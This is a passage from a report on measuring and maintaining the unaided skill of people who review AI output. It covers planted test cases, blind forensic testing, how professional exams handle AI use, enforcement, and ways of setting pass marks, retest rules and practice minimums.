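The method depends on the fictitious threats looking real. To test this, Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 images from the airport's system. The officers judged 34 per cent of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat overlapped another object in an impossible way, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The officers judged 65 per cent of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of the images of bags.

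Officers at this airport detected 88 per cent of the fictitious threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overestimate how many real threats officers would find, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. An officer might learn to look for flaws in the images rather than for weapons. The hit rate also leaves out false alarms. It is better supported as a way of comparing officers, since those who detect more fictitious threats also do better in a certification test.

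The study may have missed some problems. The officers could rate only flaws they consciously noticed, and they see so few real bombs that they may not know exactly what one should look like. Ratings from experienced reviewers would also be a useful check on seeded errors in other work, but would not prove that the errors are realistic.

Planting errors should be easier in text and code than in X-rays. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that airports could prepare complete images of bags with threats and inspect them for flaws beforehand, but could use them only where officers can't see the actual bag. A moderator or code reviewer has no physical object to compare with what's on the screen, so an employer can insert a whole prepared post or code change. The employer needs a reliable way to withdraw the planted case if the reviewer approves it, or the test could put a real fault into the product.

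### When people know they are being tested

Reviewers may take more care when they know they are being tested. In 1977, researchers sent forensic laboratories some samples declared as tests and others disguised as ordinary evidence. The laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites this result as a reason to test analysts without their knowledge, and describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center has done so since 2015.

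A separate quality division at the centre invents the cases. It gives each one a fictitious suspect, a police incident number and an address in Houston, and packages the evidence as the police would. For a drink-driving case, staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and put it in an ordinary police collection kit. For fingerprint cases, employees leave their own prints, which the local database holds under false names. By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 disguised samples, and analysts had completed 901. Analysts told the division that they had recognised 51 of these as tests.

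*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl et al., 2022) reports results for examiners who judge whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. Over five and a half years, the examiners completed 51 disguised test cases. They never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer, they called 225 (43 per cent) inconclusive. The published figure is 40.3 per cent, which also counts items that were unsuitable for comparison. When the items came from different guns, the examiners called 74 per cent of the comparisons inconclusive.

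The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as a satisfactory answer, which is reasonable for evidence in a criminal trial, especially since the laboratory made some items difficult on purpose. But a record without errors can then reflect caution as well as skill. A test for people who review AI output needs a rule for scoring "unsure" or "escalate" before anyone takes it. One option is to count escalation as a hit when the case contains an error and as a false alarm when it does not, since escalating takes up a colleague's time in either case.

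The Houston results are better evidence about the laboratory than about any one examiner, because a second examiner verified every comparison and the reported answers are therefore joint. Neuman and colleagues aim for disguised cases equal to about 5 per cent of the section's usual output, or one a month. Spread across 11 examiners, that came to an average of fewer than five cases each over the whole period. Disguised tests can show whether an organisation's checking works, but certifying an individual takes far more cases.

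Some evidence suggests that people do worse when they know they are being tested. Miglioretti and colleagues summarise a study by Gur and colleagues in which nine radiologists read mammograms more accurately in clinical practice than they read the same mammograms in a test. They may have tried harder when a patient's health depended on the answer. A test score can therefore overstate or understate performance at work, and an employer cannot assume which it does.

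Whether an employer should disguise a test depends on what it wants to know. During a sudden outage, reviewers know that the AI is unavailable and have good reason to concentrate, so an announced test with something at stake imitates those conditions fairly well. If the employer wants to know how carefully people check on an ordinary day, it should disguise the test. It can also combine the two approaches by scheduling shifts without AI and hiding prepared cases among the real ones. Reviewers would then know that they were working unaided but not which cases were tests.

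### Effort and ability

A low score may reflect a lack of effort rather than skill, especially just after people have used AI, since experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that they then give up more easily. Trattner suggests recording how long people take, how many searches they make and whether they abandon tasks. These records help, but people can spend a long time on a case without thinking hard about it, and an expert may need only seconds. The employer could also include some errors in the test that are so obvious that any qualified reviewer would catch them. A reviewer who misses several has probably stopped concentrating, and should retake the test before anyone concludes that they have lost the skill.

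A short test can also overstate how well someone judges unaided, because a reviewer may pass by concentrating intensely for two hours and still miss many errors in an outage that lasts for weeks. If the employer's plan depends on people working unaided for that long, one short session is not enough to test them.

### Do test scores predict performance at work?

Breast screening provides the best evidence, because hospitals eventually learn which women had cancer. Everyone who reads breast-screening images in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, which issues sets of 60 test cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). The sets contain more cancers than ordinary screening does, including difficult ones.

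Chen, James and Jenkins (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, compared the test scores of 452 readers with their results in actual screening. Readers with unusually low scores detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, about 9 per cent fewer than the 7.9 the other readers detected. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, these are group averages, and some low scorers may perform well in practice.

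For individuals, the link between test and clinical performance can be weak. Miglioretti and colleagues ranked 83 American radiologists by their test results and by their clinical results over one to three years. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.15 for the hit rate, which could be due to chance, and 0.14 for correctly clearing healthy women. In the two test sets with few cancers, many of them hard to see, the correlation for the hit rate was 0.46 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69), but with twice as many cancers it was close to zero.

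This result favours tests with few, difficult errors, but it is not strong evidence. The researchers compared several groupings of the sets, and 0.46 was the highest correlation they found. In one of the sets with more cancers, radiologists who did better in the test tended to do worse in practice. Only 15 radiologists in that set had enough clinical data, so that result could easily be due to chance.

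The clinical results were themselves imprecise, which lowers any correlation with them. In the three years before the test, the radiologists had each read an average of only 26 scans that showed cancer. On that many scans, a radiologist with a true hit rate of 87 per cent could by chance record anything from about 74 to 100 per cent, so even a perfect test would not have matched the clinical rankings closely. The rarity of cancers is also a reason to use test sets, because waiting for enough real errors can take years, and a reviewer's skill may change in that time.

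Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten Australian readers judge mammograms that they had already read at work, so the patients were the same in both settings. Agreement between the two readings ranged from 0.69 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and two unrelated sets of ratings would score about 0.5. When five other readers judged one set of scans twice under the same test conditions, their agreement with themselves was only 0.77. Much of the difference between test and clinic may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, which no test can remove.

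Soh and colleagues also suspected that test conditions had inflated the hit rate. Their choice of cases is another possible explanation. Five of the ten sets contained ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the reader had missed, so the clinical hit rate was 50 per cent by design. A reader who normally catches more than half of such cancers would tend to do better on a second reading, even outside a test.

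*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* reports on 41 readers. Those with higher hit rates in the test had larger increases in the number of cancers they found at work (a correlation of 0.69), but so did those who wrongly flagged more healthy women in the test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a greater readiness to flag scans rather than sharper judgement, which is why false alarms matter here too.

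Together, the studies support using test sets to identify people with serious problems. For example, *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) identified 2.7 per cent of the readers in an international screening trial as having extremely low cancer detection. The studies do not support ranking competent readers by small differences in score, or treating someone just below a pass mark as clearly worse than someone just above it.

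Employers will find it harder to check a test of unaided judgement if their reviewers of AI output always work with AI help, because there will be no real unaided work to compare with the test results. Regular shifts without AI help would supply some. Independent experts could then recheck a sample of the decisions, including cases the reviewers passed, because checking only flagged cases would not reveal errors the reviewers missed.

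## What AI help do exams and work-sample tests allow?

Employers that want to test reviewers without AI have to decide which tools to ban and how to enforce the ban, as do professional exam bodies. An exam body can forbid AI, supply every candidate with the same AI, or set separate parts with and without it. Most of the bodies described below forbid AI in at least some of their exams, and a few let candidates bring whatever AI they like. None sets the same kind of task both with and without AI, which an employer would need to do to compare a reviewer's unaided and assisted performance.

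### Open-book exams for doctors

In the United States, specialist boards certify doctors and then reassess them throughout their careers. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) lets doctors take this reassessment online, outside a test centre, by answering at least 500 of 600 questions over five years. Under ABIM's code of conduct, they may use printed or electronic resources as they would in daily practice, but may not get help from other people or share the questions. ABIM's *To Share or Not to Share* (2025) warns doctors against copying an entire question into an AI tool. *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* (McDonald, 2026), by the board's president, repeated the warning two months later.

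Both warnings are mainly about keeping the questions secret. They leave it unclear whether a doctor may describe the problem to a chatbot in different words and ask what to do. If this is allowed, a correct answer may show only that the doctor knows how to consult an AI, although ABIM presents certification as evidence that a doctor's own knowledge is up to date.

The American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology has a stricter rule. Its doctors can read set journal articles and answer questions on them instead of sitting a supervised exam. ABPN (2026) lets them use AI to read or summarise the articles, but not to "generate, assist with, or inform" their answers. They must switch off any feature that could do so by accident, such as a PDF reader that produces AI answers when someone searches a document, and declare before each exam that they have not used AI to answer the questions. The board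 evidently wants to measure the doctor's own understanding of the research. But a doctor who has read only an AI summary may just be repeating its interpretation, and the board would struggle to detect this.

The American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM) also runs open-book modules, which doctors take alone and pass with a score of 84 per cent. ABEM's *MyEMCert Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, updated in August 2026, repeats physicians' advice to use "resources and tools you normally would on a shift" and does not mention AI. As more emergency doctors use AI on their shifts, this wording would allow it in the exam without anyone having decided to. ABEM's *Policy on Exam Irregularities* (2024) lists accessing outside information during an exam as cheating, so looking something up is normal in these modules but misconduct in another of the board's tests.

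Open-book rules fit a doctor's job fairly well, since a doctor with a puzzling case should look things up. They are less suitable for testing overseers, because the tool an overseer normally uses may have failed. An employer should therefore name the permitted tools rather than refer to normal practice.

If the examiner supplies the reference material, everyone has the same help. According to Rosh Review's *All You Need to Know for the Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification*, a guide from an exam-preparation company, ABIM lets candidates take an exam at a test centre every ten years instead of answering its questions online, and they may consult UpToDate, an online medical reference, during the exam.

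When chatbots spread in 2023, Bond University in Australia explicitly allowed its medical students to use them in written tests. Tepper (2024) explains in *Use of Generative AI in Open Book Progress Tests* that the university had already opened these tests to online resources because doctors commonly use such resources at work. The tests cover what new doctors need to know, but if a chatbot can answer the questions, a good score no longer shows that the student knows the material.

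Of all doctors, radiologists do the work most like checking AI output, but the American Board of Radiology does not yet test how well they use clinical AI. The board says hospitals have adopted AI too unevenly for it to set a standard level of skill. It expects to test this skill once AI becomes an expected part of effective practice. An employer whose reviewers all use the same tool can set a standard much sooner.

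### Accountancy and law

Accountancy bodies often ban AI in exams but accept it elsewhere. CIPFA, which trains public-sector accountants in the UK, forbids it in all live exams but lets students use it in coursework as a clearly referenced source. Lategan (2025), in *Use of AI in Preparation for APC Exam*, told training offices that the South African institute SAICA accepts that candidates may use generative AI to prepare for its professional competence exam once some of the material has been released in advance. CIPFA's arrangement comes close to a two-part exam, but its coursework and exams set different tasks, so a student who does better in coursework may have benefited from the AI, the extra time or a topic that suited them better.

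BCS, the British professional body for computing, requires candidates to complete its multiple-choice exams without additional support, including AI, because it designs them to test "the learner's own knowledge" (*Using AI in Assessments*, 2026). This is a common reason for banning AI in exams.

In exams with permitted texts, the accountancy body ICAEW supplies the text inside the exam software. Candidates can search it but can't see notes they made in it beforehand, according to ICAEW's *Permitted texts*. An examiner could likewise give every candidate the same AI model, without their own saved conversations or instructions.

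Some bodies have kept the same exam but changed where candidates take it. Since March 2026, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has held its scheduled exams at test centres, except in countries that have none. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* refers only to evolving technology, but City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* attributes the decision to students cheating with AI. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating methods were outpacing the safeguards, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026).

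The LSAT, an admission test for American law schools, also returned to test centres, in August 2026. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reports that the change followed a scandal over cheating services in mainland China. AI was not the main reason. The test measures critical reading and reasoning, which are much of what a reviewer of AI-written reports needs, but it doesn't require knowledge of any particular field.

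It is still uncertain how the growing use of AI in legal work should change what bar exams test. An expert quoted in the ABA Journal did not expect an answer in 2026. An exam without AI can show what a lawyer or accountant can work out alone, but not how well they would catch a mistake in an AI-written contract or set of accounts.

### Security certifications

Certifications for penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, are the closest to a red-teamer's work. The exams are practical, so they are effectively work-sample tests.

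OffSec, a company that trains and certifies such testers, has opposite rules on AI help for two of its exams. The OSCP+ exam lets candidates use notes and online resources but not AI chatbots. OffSec compares using a chatbot to getting help from another person, and argues that candidates would rely on the chatbot instead of applying their own methods. OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide*, last edited in April 2026, says the exam tests skill in finding and exploiting weaknesses, "not in automating the process".

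The company does allow Google's AI Overview, which puts an AI-written answer above the search results, because it considers it a search enhancement rather than an interactive assistant. But a search query can be almost the same as a question to a chatbot. An employer that wanted a test without AI would have to block these answers or supply the documentation offline.

OffSec's newer exam, OSAI, certifies people to attack systems that include AI. The earliest exam date OffSec opened was 15 July 2026. Candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network and another 24 to submit a report. OffSec strongly encourages them to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely challenging. They must document every command and script so that a competent reader could repeat the attack, but they don't have to state which steps the AI suggested. A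 pass therefore shows that the candidate and the AI can carry out an attack together, as they would on the job while the tools are working. It is little evidence of what the candidate could do without AI.

TCM Security, another certification company, lets candidates use AI if they state in their report where, why and how they used it. They must not use it to generate their answers or to replace their own understanding. TCM Security's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* gives the example of a candidate who asks a chatbot to pick out suspicious events from a computer's logs, then checks those events against a timeline the candidate built by hand. An examiner can see the timeline, but usually has to trust the candidate about who built it.

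CREST, an international body that certifies testers and accredits their firms, keeps exam candidates offline. Its red-team certification has a written part and a practical part. Under the rules in CREST's *CCRTS FAQs*, candidates take the written part at a test centre without books, notes, internet access or electronic devices. In CREST's practical exams, candidates work in a lab with no internet connection, according to CREST (2024). They can bring up to 100 megabytes of their own notes and scripts if they upload them at least 24 hours beforehand.

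These rules don't mention AI, but candidates can't consult an online chatbot without an internet connection, and 100 megabytes is too small for a capable language model. Candidates could still upload scripts that an AI wrote beforehand, so an employer that lets reviewers bring their own checklists or scripts should ask how the reviewers made them.

The offline exam differs from most testers' daily work. In research that Simpson (2026) reports for CREST, 69 per cent of penetration-testing providers already used AI. According to CREST (2026), they used it mainly for reporting, reconnaissance and analysis, and still relied heavily on people. In July 2026, CREST introduced a separate accreditation that covers how firms govern their use of AI. Neither this accreditation nor the exam, which tests what an individual can do offline, measures how well a particular tester works with AI.

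### Hiring tests

Hiring rules may concern applicants' honesty about their past more than their performance on a task. The Judicial Appointments Commission, which selects judges in England and Wales, requires applicants to use examples from their own experience. Its policy, *Using artificial intelligence (AI)*, forbids them to use AI to invent or embellish achievements or to misrepresent their competence. Applicants who break these rules may be disqualified. The policy protects the accuracy of an application, but an accurate account of past cases doesn't test judgement, and an employer who wants to test it has to watch applicants do some of the work.

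An employer that provides AI in a coding interview also has to decide what the AI may do. A course at Carleton College, an American university, has a useful rule. Students may consult language models for any part of the final exam but may not let an AI agent take actions for them. If a model contributed substantially to an answer, students must list the model, the prompts and the part of the exam affected, according to *Using LLMs on the Final*.

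The distinction between asking a model and letting an agent act matters because students who used a coding agent understood their own code less well, as Balepur and colleagues found. For a job reviewing agent-written code, the interview could start with finished code and ask applicants to find known errors in it. Getting an agent to produce a working program may show little about an applicant's ability to find errors.

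### How well enforcement works

A test centre makes it much harder to use a chatbot, since the examiner supplies the computer and watches the room. But candidates can still smuggle in devices or send someone else to take the exam. ADC's *Wand scanning at Pearson Professional Centres* (2026) told candidates for Australian dental exams that, from September, the centres would scan them for unauthorised devices and check for impostors. The scans use infrared and metal detection to find small cameras and other hidden electronics, according to Pearson VUE's *Security Scanning Candidate Handout*.

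Exam centres are also inconvenient. Students told PQ Magazine, in *Remote exams U-turn*, that Northern Ireland had only one ACCA centre, and one student described a 280-mile round trip to sit an exam. An employer whose reviewers already work in an office could supervise a test there at little cost. If the reviewers work remotely, the employer would have to pay for travel or accept weaker control.

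In *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, Krinsky reports that about 40 per cent of LSAT candidates sat the exam remotely, but they accounted for most of the scores that the organisers held back. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely as a candidate at a centre to have a score held. However, a held score doesn't prove cheating, and the figures don't include cheats whom nobody suspected. Krinsky also warns that testing at centres is "not a panacea".

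Remote exams differ in whether someone watches candidates live. OffSec says that candidates for its OSCP+ must do everything on a computer that a supervisor monitors during the exam. The Institutes, an American education body, instead records its remote exams, and its staff review the recordings only as needed, according to its *Virtual Exam Proctoring*. A recording helps an examiner investigate suspected cheating, but cheating goes unnoticed if nothing prompts a review. The LSAT's organisers still allow some people to test remotely, such as those who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre. Krinsky says in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that a person will supervise these candidates in real time.

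Some boards rely more on trust. The psychiatry board asks doctors for a declaration, and ABIM relies on their professionalism, backed by statistical checks for suspicious patterns of answers. Rules alone can fail badly, as they did with the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. Doctors might follow the rules more carefully because they could lose their certification, but a reviewer whose job depends on the score has more reason to cheat than a volunteer.

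The people an employer pays to prepare the test may also secretly use AI. If they use it to decide the correct answers, the employer ends up scoring reviewers by how closely they agree with the AI. The answer key will contain the AI's mistakes, and a reviewer who catches one will be marked wrong. The employer should therefore supervise the people who write the answers at least as closely as the people who take the test.

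Statistical checks and AI-text detectors have hit rates and false-alarm rates, just as reviewers do. Suppose that 10 of 200 candidates cheat, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of cheats but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest candidates (the figures are invented). It would flag eight cheats and nine or ten honest people. In an assessment the size of ABIM's online one, with nearly 90,000 participants, even one false alarm per 1,000 honest doctors would put about 90 under suspicion. Text detectors are also little use in tests where reviewers only approve or reject cases, because there is no text to analyse.

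The follow-up questions that Peh and colleagues propose would catch people who submitted work they don't understand, but not people who got the answer from an AI and then studied it carefully. Such questions suit written reports better than a test made up of hundreds of quick decisions.

McDonald reports that when doctors commit the most serious violations, ABIM invalidates their online assessments and requires them to take a supervised exam instead. An employer with doubts about a reviewer's remote test could similarly repeat it in the office, without first having to prove that the reviewer cheated.

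McDonald says only that the number of offenders is small. Even an exact count would not give the failure rate of ABIM's checks, because it would leave out the cheaters they missed. An examiner could measure that rate by recruiting volunteers to cheat and counting how many go undetected. Planting errors in a reviewer's queue measures the reviewer's failure rate in the same way.

### Realistic conditions or a test of the tool

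TCM Security argues that banning AI would create "a disconnect between our exams and real-world practice". If most penetration-testing firms use AI, an exam without it may reward people for manual work that nobody still does on the job. It may also fail to test whether they can direct an AI and notice when it is wrong, which a reviewer needs to do every day.

Opponents of AI in tests reply that allowing it makes the score depend on the tool. LakeCTF, a contest in which people break into deliberately flawed programs, bans every kind of generative AI. *The no-LLM policy* explains that the best strategy in such contests is now to optimise AI agents rather than learn the skills, and that beginners lose the motivation to learn when others can solve a challenge with a single prompt.

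Whether allowing AI makes a test more realistic depends on which conditions the employer wants to imitate. A test with AI is closer to a reviewer's ordinary day, but a test without AI is the realistic one if the reviewer has to cover an outage. OffSec's two policies are therefore compatible, provided employers don't treat the certificates as interchangeable.

One objection to allowing AI help is that the score reflects the AI's ability rather than the candidate's. An examiner can check this by having the AI take the test alone. If the AI passes, a candidate's pass with its help is no evidence of the candidate's skill. If the AI fails, a candidate who passes with its help must have added something, though this could be better prompting rather than knowledge of the subject.

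This check works only if the examiner knows which AI the candidates are using. If they bring their own, someone with an expensive subscription may beat a more skilful colleague with a free one, and a score from July may not be comparable with one from December because the models have changed. Giving everyone the same version solves both problems for a while. But that version will soon differ from the one people use at work, so the examiner has to update it from time to time and measure again what the AI can do alone.

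### Four candidates in a two-part exam

Suppose an employer gives four reviewers 100 errors and 100 sound cases to judge without AI, then a matched set to judge with an AI the employer supplies. On its own, the AI catches 80 of the 100 errors in the matched set. All four reviewers accept its correct warnings, and each wrongly flags 10 sound cases in each part. The scores in the table are invented.

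| | Errors caught without AI | Errors caught with AI | Caught among the 20 that the AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 80 | 94 | 14 |
| Ben | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| Carla | 45 | 92 | 12 |
| Dev | 45 | 81 | 1 |

If the employer ran only the part without AI, Asha and Ben would look equally good. But Ben adds almost nothing to the AI in ordinary work, probably because he stops looking when the AI finds no problem. The employer might also reject Carla, who catches more than half of the errors the AI misses. She may be good at using the AI to understand unfamiliar material and then noticing what it missed.

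If the employer ran only the part of the test with AI, Asha and Carla would look about equally good, and so would Ben and Dev. But during an AI outage, Asha and Ben would each catch 35 more errors in every 100 than Carla and Dev. If the pass mark with AI were 80, all four reviewers would pass, but so would the AI on its own.

With both results, the employer could put Asha and Ben on call for outages and have Asha and Carla check the AI's work on ordinary days. Ben could also check the AI's work if recording his own verdict first made him search more thoroughly. Carla needs unaided practice before she covers an outage, and Dev needs training for both roles.

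The part with AI has to contain enough errors that the AI misses. Twenty are enough to distinguish Asha's 14 from Ben's 2, but not from Carla's 12. The employer could add more, but if the AI is wrong much more often than usual, reviewers may distrust it and check more carefully than they would at work. Two parts of this size would take about 33 hours per person at five minutes a case, so the employer may have to spread them over several weeks.

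The order of the parts matters too. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people did worse alone just after using AI, so the employer should put the unaided part first to measure skill most clearly. But in a real outage, reviewers lose the AI in the middle of their work. To find out how they would cope in the first few hours, the employer should test them without AI immediately after a normal assisted shift.

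## How should pass marks, practice minimums and retests be set?

The best starting point for a pass mark is the share of errors that reviewers must catch while the AI is unavailable. The pass mark has to be somewhat higher than that share, because a lucky reviewer can score above their true ability and because skill fades between tests.

### The barely competent candidate

Many licensing bodies set pass marks with the Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Judges who know the job imagine a borderline candidate, who has only the minimum knowledge and skill needed for a licence (Assessment Strategies Inc., *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting*, 2014). Each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would get each question right. As Ricker explains, the sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the average across the judges is the pass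 mark for the test.

Suppose five judges review 40 faulty code changes, and the totals of their estimates are 26, 28, 30, 31 and 35. The pass mark is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. Ricker measures the uncertainty by the standard deviation of the judges' totals, which is about 3.4 cases here. Another panel could easily have chosen 28 or 32.

The method adjusts the pass mark for difficulty. If the next set of errors is subtler, the judges expect a borderline reviewer to catch fewer, and the mark falls. But the judges need a shared idea of what a borderline practitioner can do. Doctors have one after decades of training and examining each other, but people who review AI-written code may not. The mark also reflects what people in the job can manage rather than what safety requires. If borderline reviewers catch only half of some dangerous kind of error, the judges will set the mark for that kind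 at half.

### Working back from the errors that can get through

The alternative is to start from the harm. Suppose a software company expects 20 serious faults during a typical outage of its automated checker and can tolerate five of them reaching customers. Its reviewers then have to catch 75 per cent. Gan and Gan would have the company also fix an acceptable false-alarm rate, and combine the two into the sensitivity its reviewers need:

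required d′ = z(1 − false-alarm rate) + z(required hit rate)

With 5 per cent false alarms, a 75 per cent hit rate requires a d′ of 1.645 + 0.674, or about 2.32.

The company needs its whole arrangement to catch 75 per cent of faults, but not necessarily each person. If two reviewers check every change, each catches half the faults, and their mistakes are independent, they will together catch 75 per cent. In practice the same faults tend to be hard for both, so each would have to catch more than half. A company that relies on pairs should therefore test some reviewers in pairs.

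Angoff judges can still check whether the requirement is realistic. If they think a borderline expert would catch 60 per cent and safety requires 90, lowering the mark to 60 would not make releases safe enough. The company would need to add a second independent check or stop releasing software during an outage.

### How chance affects the result

A test samples a reviewer's ability, so some people will wrongly pass or fail at any pass mark. The table shows how often reviewers at three levels of ability would reach a 75 per cent mark, assuming every error is equally hard for them and their answers are independent.

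| Share of errors the reviewer truly detects | Passes with 40 errors (30 or more) | Passes with 200 errors (150 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31% | 7% |
| 75% | 58% | 54% |
| 80% | 84% | 97% |

A reviewer who detects 70 per cent of errors is below the standard but would still pass the shorter test, with 40 errors, almost a third of the time. With 200 errors, the chance drops to 7 per cent. The extra 160 cases would take about 13 hours at five minutes each, not counting any added cases without errors. Even on the longer test, a reviewer exactly at the standard would pass only slightly more than half the time.

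The employer could make the short test stricter. If it required 33 out of 40, only 6 per cent of reviewers who catch 70 per cent of faults would pass, but 56 per cent of those who catch 80 per cent would fail. Whether it is worse to pass a weak reviewer or fail a good one depends on the work. In an outage with 20 faults, someone who catches 70 per cent misses six on average, one more than the company can tolerate. For most software, one extra missed fault does little harm, and failing good reviewers may be worse if it leaves too few people to cover the queue. If a single missed fault could kill someone, the stricter mark makes more sense.

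How to interpret a failure also depends on the mix of people taking the test. Suppose that 90 of 100 reviewers have a true detection rate of 80 per cent and the other 10 have a rate of 70 per cent. On a test with 40 errors and a pass mark of 30, about 14 of the good reviewers and seven of the weaker ones would fail. Two-thirds of those who failed would be good enough, so a first failure is a reason to test someone further rather than remove them.

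### Retakes

Retakes correct some of these mistakes but give weaker reviewers another chance to pass by luck. The 70 per cent reviewer has a 31 per cent chance of passing the short test once, and a 52 per cent chance of passing at least once in two attempts. An employer can limit this by adding the two results together and requiring anyone who failed the first test to reach 60 out of 80 overall. The 70 per cent reviewer's overall chance of passing is then 36 per cent. The 80 per cent reviewer still has a 93 per cent chance, compared with 97 per cent if the second attempt counted alone.

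The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires people who examine cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer to take a 10-slide test every year and score at least 90 per cent. Anyone who fails takes another 10-slide test, and anyone who fails that takes a 20-slide one. If each slide were simply right or wrong, someone who gets 80 per cent of slides right on average would have a 38 per cent chance of passing the first test and a 61 per cent chance of passing one of the first two. The real scoring is more complicated, with partial credit for some answers.

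Few people fail proficiency tests in reading Pap smears. In 2025, 290 of 8,535 did (3.4 per cent), according to *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. CAP Today's *Pap proficiency testing* reports that only six doctors in one large testing programme failed two or three retests between 2006 and 2013. These figures could mean that almost everyone is competent, that the slides are easy or that the retake rules are lenient, but we can't tell which from pass rates alone.

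Pathologists who work without a cytotechnologist, the specialist who screens slides before the pathologist sees them, had a pass rate of 84 per cent in 2025, compared with 97 per cent for other pathologists. Their rate has been the lower of the two every year since 2016. This group had only 183 pathologists, and they may differ from the others in other ways, such as how many slides they see.

Professional societies whose members take the test criticized it soon after it began. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (2006), a consortium of them objected that agreement among three pathologists was not enough to establish the right answer. In one workshop, 67 per cent of participants gave the official diagnosis for one slide, compared with 92 and 94 per cent for two other slides with the same official diagnosis. The consortium wanted examiners to try out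 every slide before using it in the test and discard those on which too few practitioners agreed with the official answer.

That would make the test fairer, but it would also remove many of the hardest cases. For overseers, the subtle errors that most people miss may be the ones that matter. The employer can keep a deliberately planted error in the test even if most reviewers miss it, because it is certain to be an error.

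The consortium also objected that the test made people work alone and without computer-assisted screening, when many laboratories no longer worked that way. This is a good objection if the test is meant to measure the quality of everyday service, but a weaker one if the laboratory plans to keep working when the computer fails.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some licences require recent practice as well as tests. US reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. After a lapse, the federal regulations in eCFR's *Licenses* require 40 supervised hours, including a full tour of the plant and every required shift handover. The employer must then certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

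The quarterly minimum is 56 or 60 hours at a power plant. At other reactors, such as those used for research, it is four hours, and the supervised return takes six hours instead of 40. The regulators evidently thought the amount of practice should depend on the job, but the rules don't justify either figure with a measured rate of skill loss.

Ordinary shifts give operators little practice at handling emergencies, so the rules require it separately. Under the standard programme, operators must practise certain events every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and can do so on a simulator. They must also pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam in each training cycle, which lasts at most two years. The licence expires after six years.

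These rules may change, because in September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed an overhaul of its reactor regulations that would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

eCFR's *Pilot qualification* sets the practice minimum for airline pilots in actions rather than hours. Within the previous 90 days, a pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they will fly, either in the air or in an approved simulator. After a lapse, the pilot must make three more with a check pilot supervising, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing to the lowest limits the airline is authorised to use. The check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient and can require further manoeuvres first.

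Pilots can meet a minimum like this without keeping up the skill, as the long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck and colleagues probably did. The rule also doesn't require pilots to fly the take-offs and landings without automation.

Gan and Gan suggest adapting these rules for reviewers. An employer that does so should copy their structure but not their numbers, and schedule separate practice on rare and serious errors. It should also score some reviews as well as count them, because a reviewer can approve 50 cases without looking at them properly.

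### How much practice is enough?

Gan and Gan would set the practice minimum by the required detection rate rather than by hours. To maintain their capability, meaning the part of their d′ squared that comes from trained skill, a reviewer has to gain as much through practice and training each period as they lose.

In their illustration, detecting half of all errors with 5 per cent false alarms requires a capability of 2.46. If a reviewer loses 10 per cent of that each period, practice has to replace about 0.25. If an hour of practice added 0.02, an invented figure, the minimum would be about 12 hours per period. If the practice gave no feedback and added only half as much, the minimum would be about 25 hours.

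To estimate the real figures, an employer would test a team repeatedly, record each person's practice and training, and fit a regression that predicts each score from the person's previous score and their practice. The weight on the previous score estimates how much capability remains from one test to the next. Measurement error makes this weight too small, so skill appears to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan's remedy is to split each test into two halves and use one half's score as a statistical instrument for the other's, which works because the random errors in the two halves are unrelated. This still needs a lot of data because one test measures an individual's d′ only roughly, and any practice minimum set without that data is a guess.

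### Why the pass mark should exceed the requirement

If an employer starts retraining its reviewers when the AI fails, their skill may keep fading until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much capability the employer needs at the start.

Suppose the work requires a capability of 1, people lose 10 per cent of their capability each period, and new training first helps four periods after the outage begins. The employer's reviewers must then make the present decision and the next three without help from new training. If they start at exactly 1, they will have 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 at the next three decisions, all below the requirement. To have 1 left after three losses, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

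In general, if a share q of capability survives each period and new training takes L periods to count, the starting stock must be the requirement divided by q^(L − 1). Each extra period of waiting raises that stock by more than the one before. With eight periods instead of four, the employer would need a starting stock of about 2.09.

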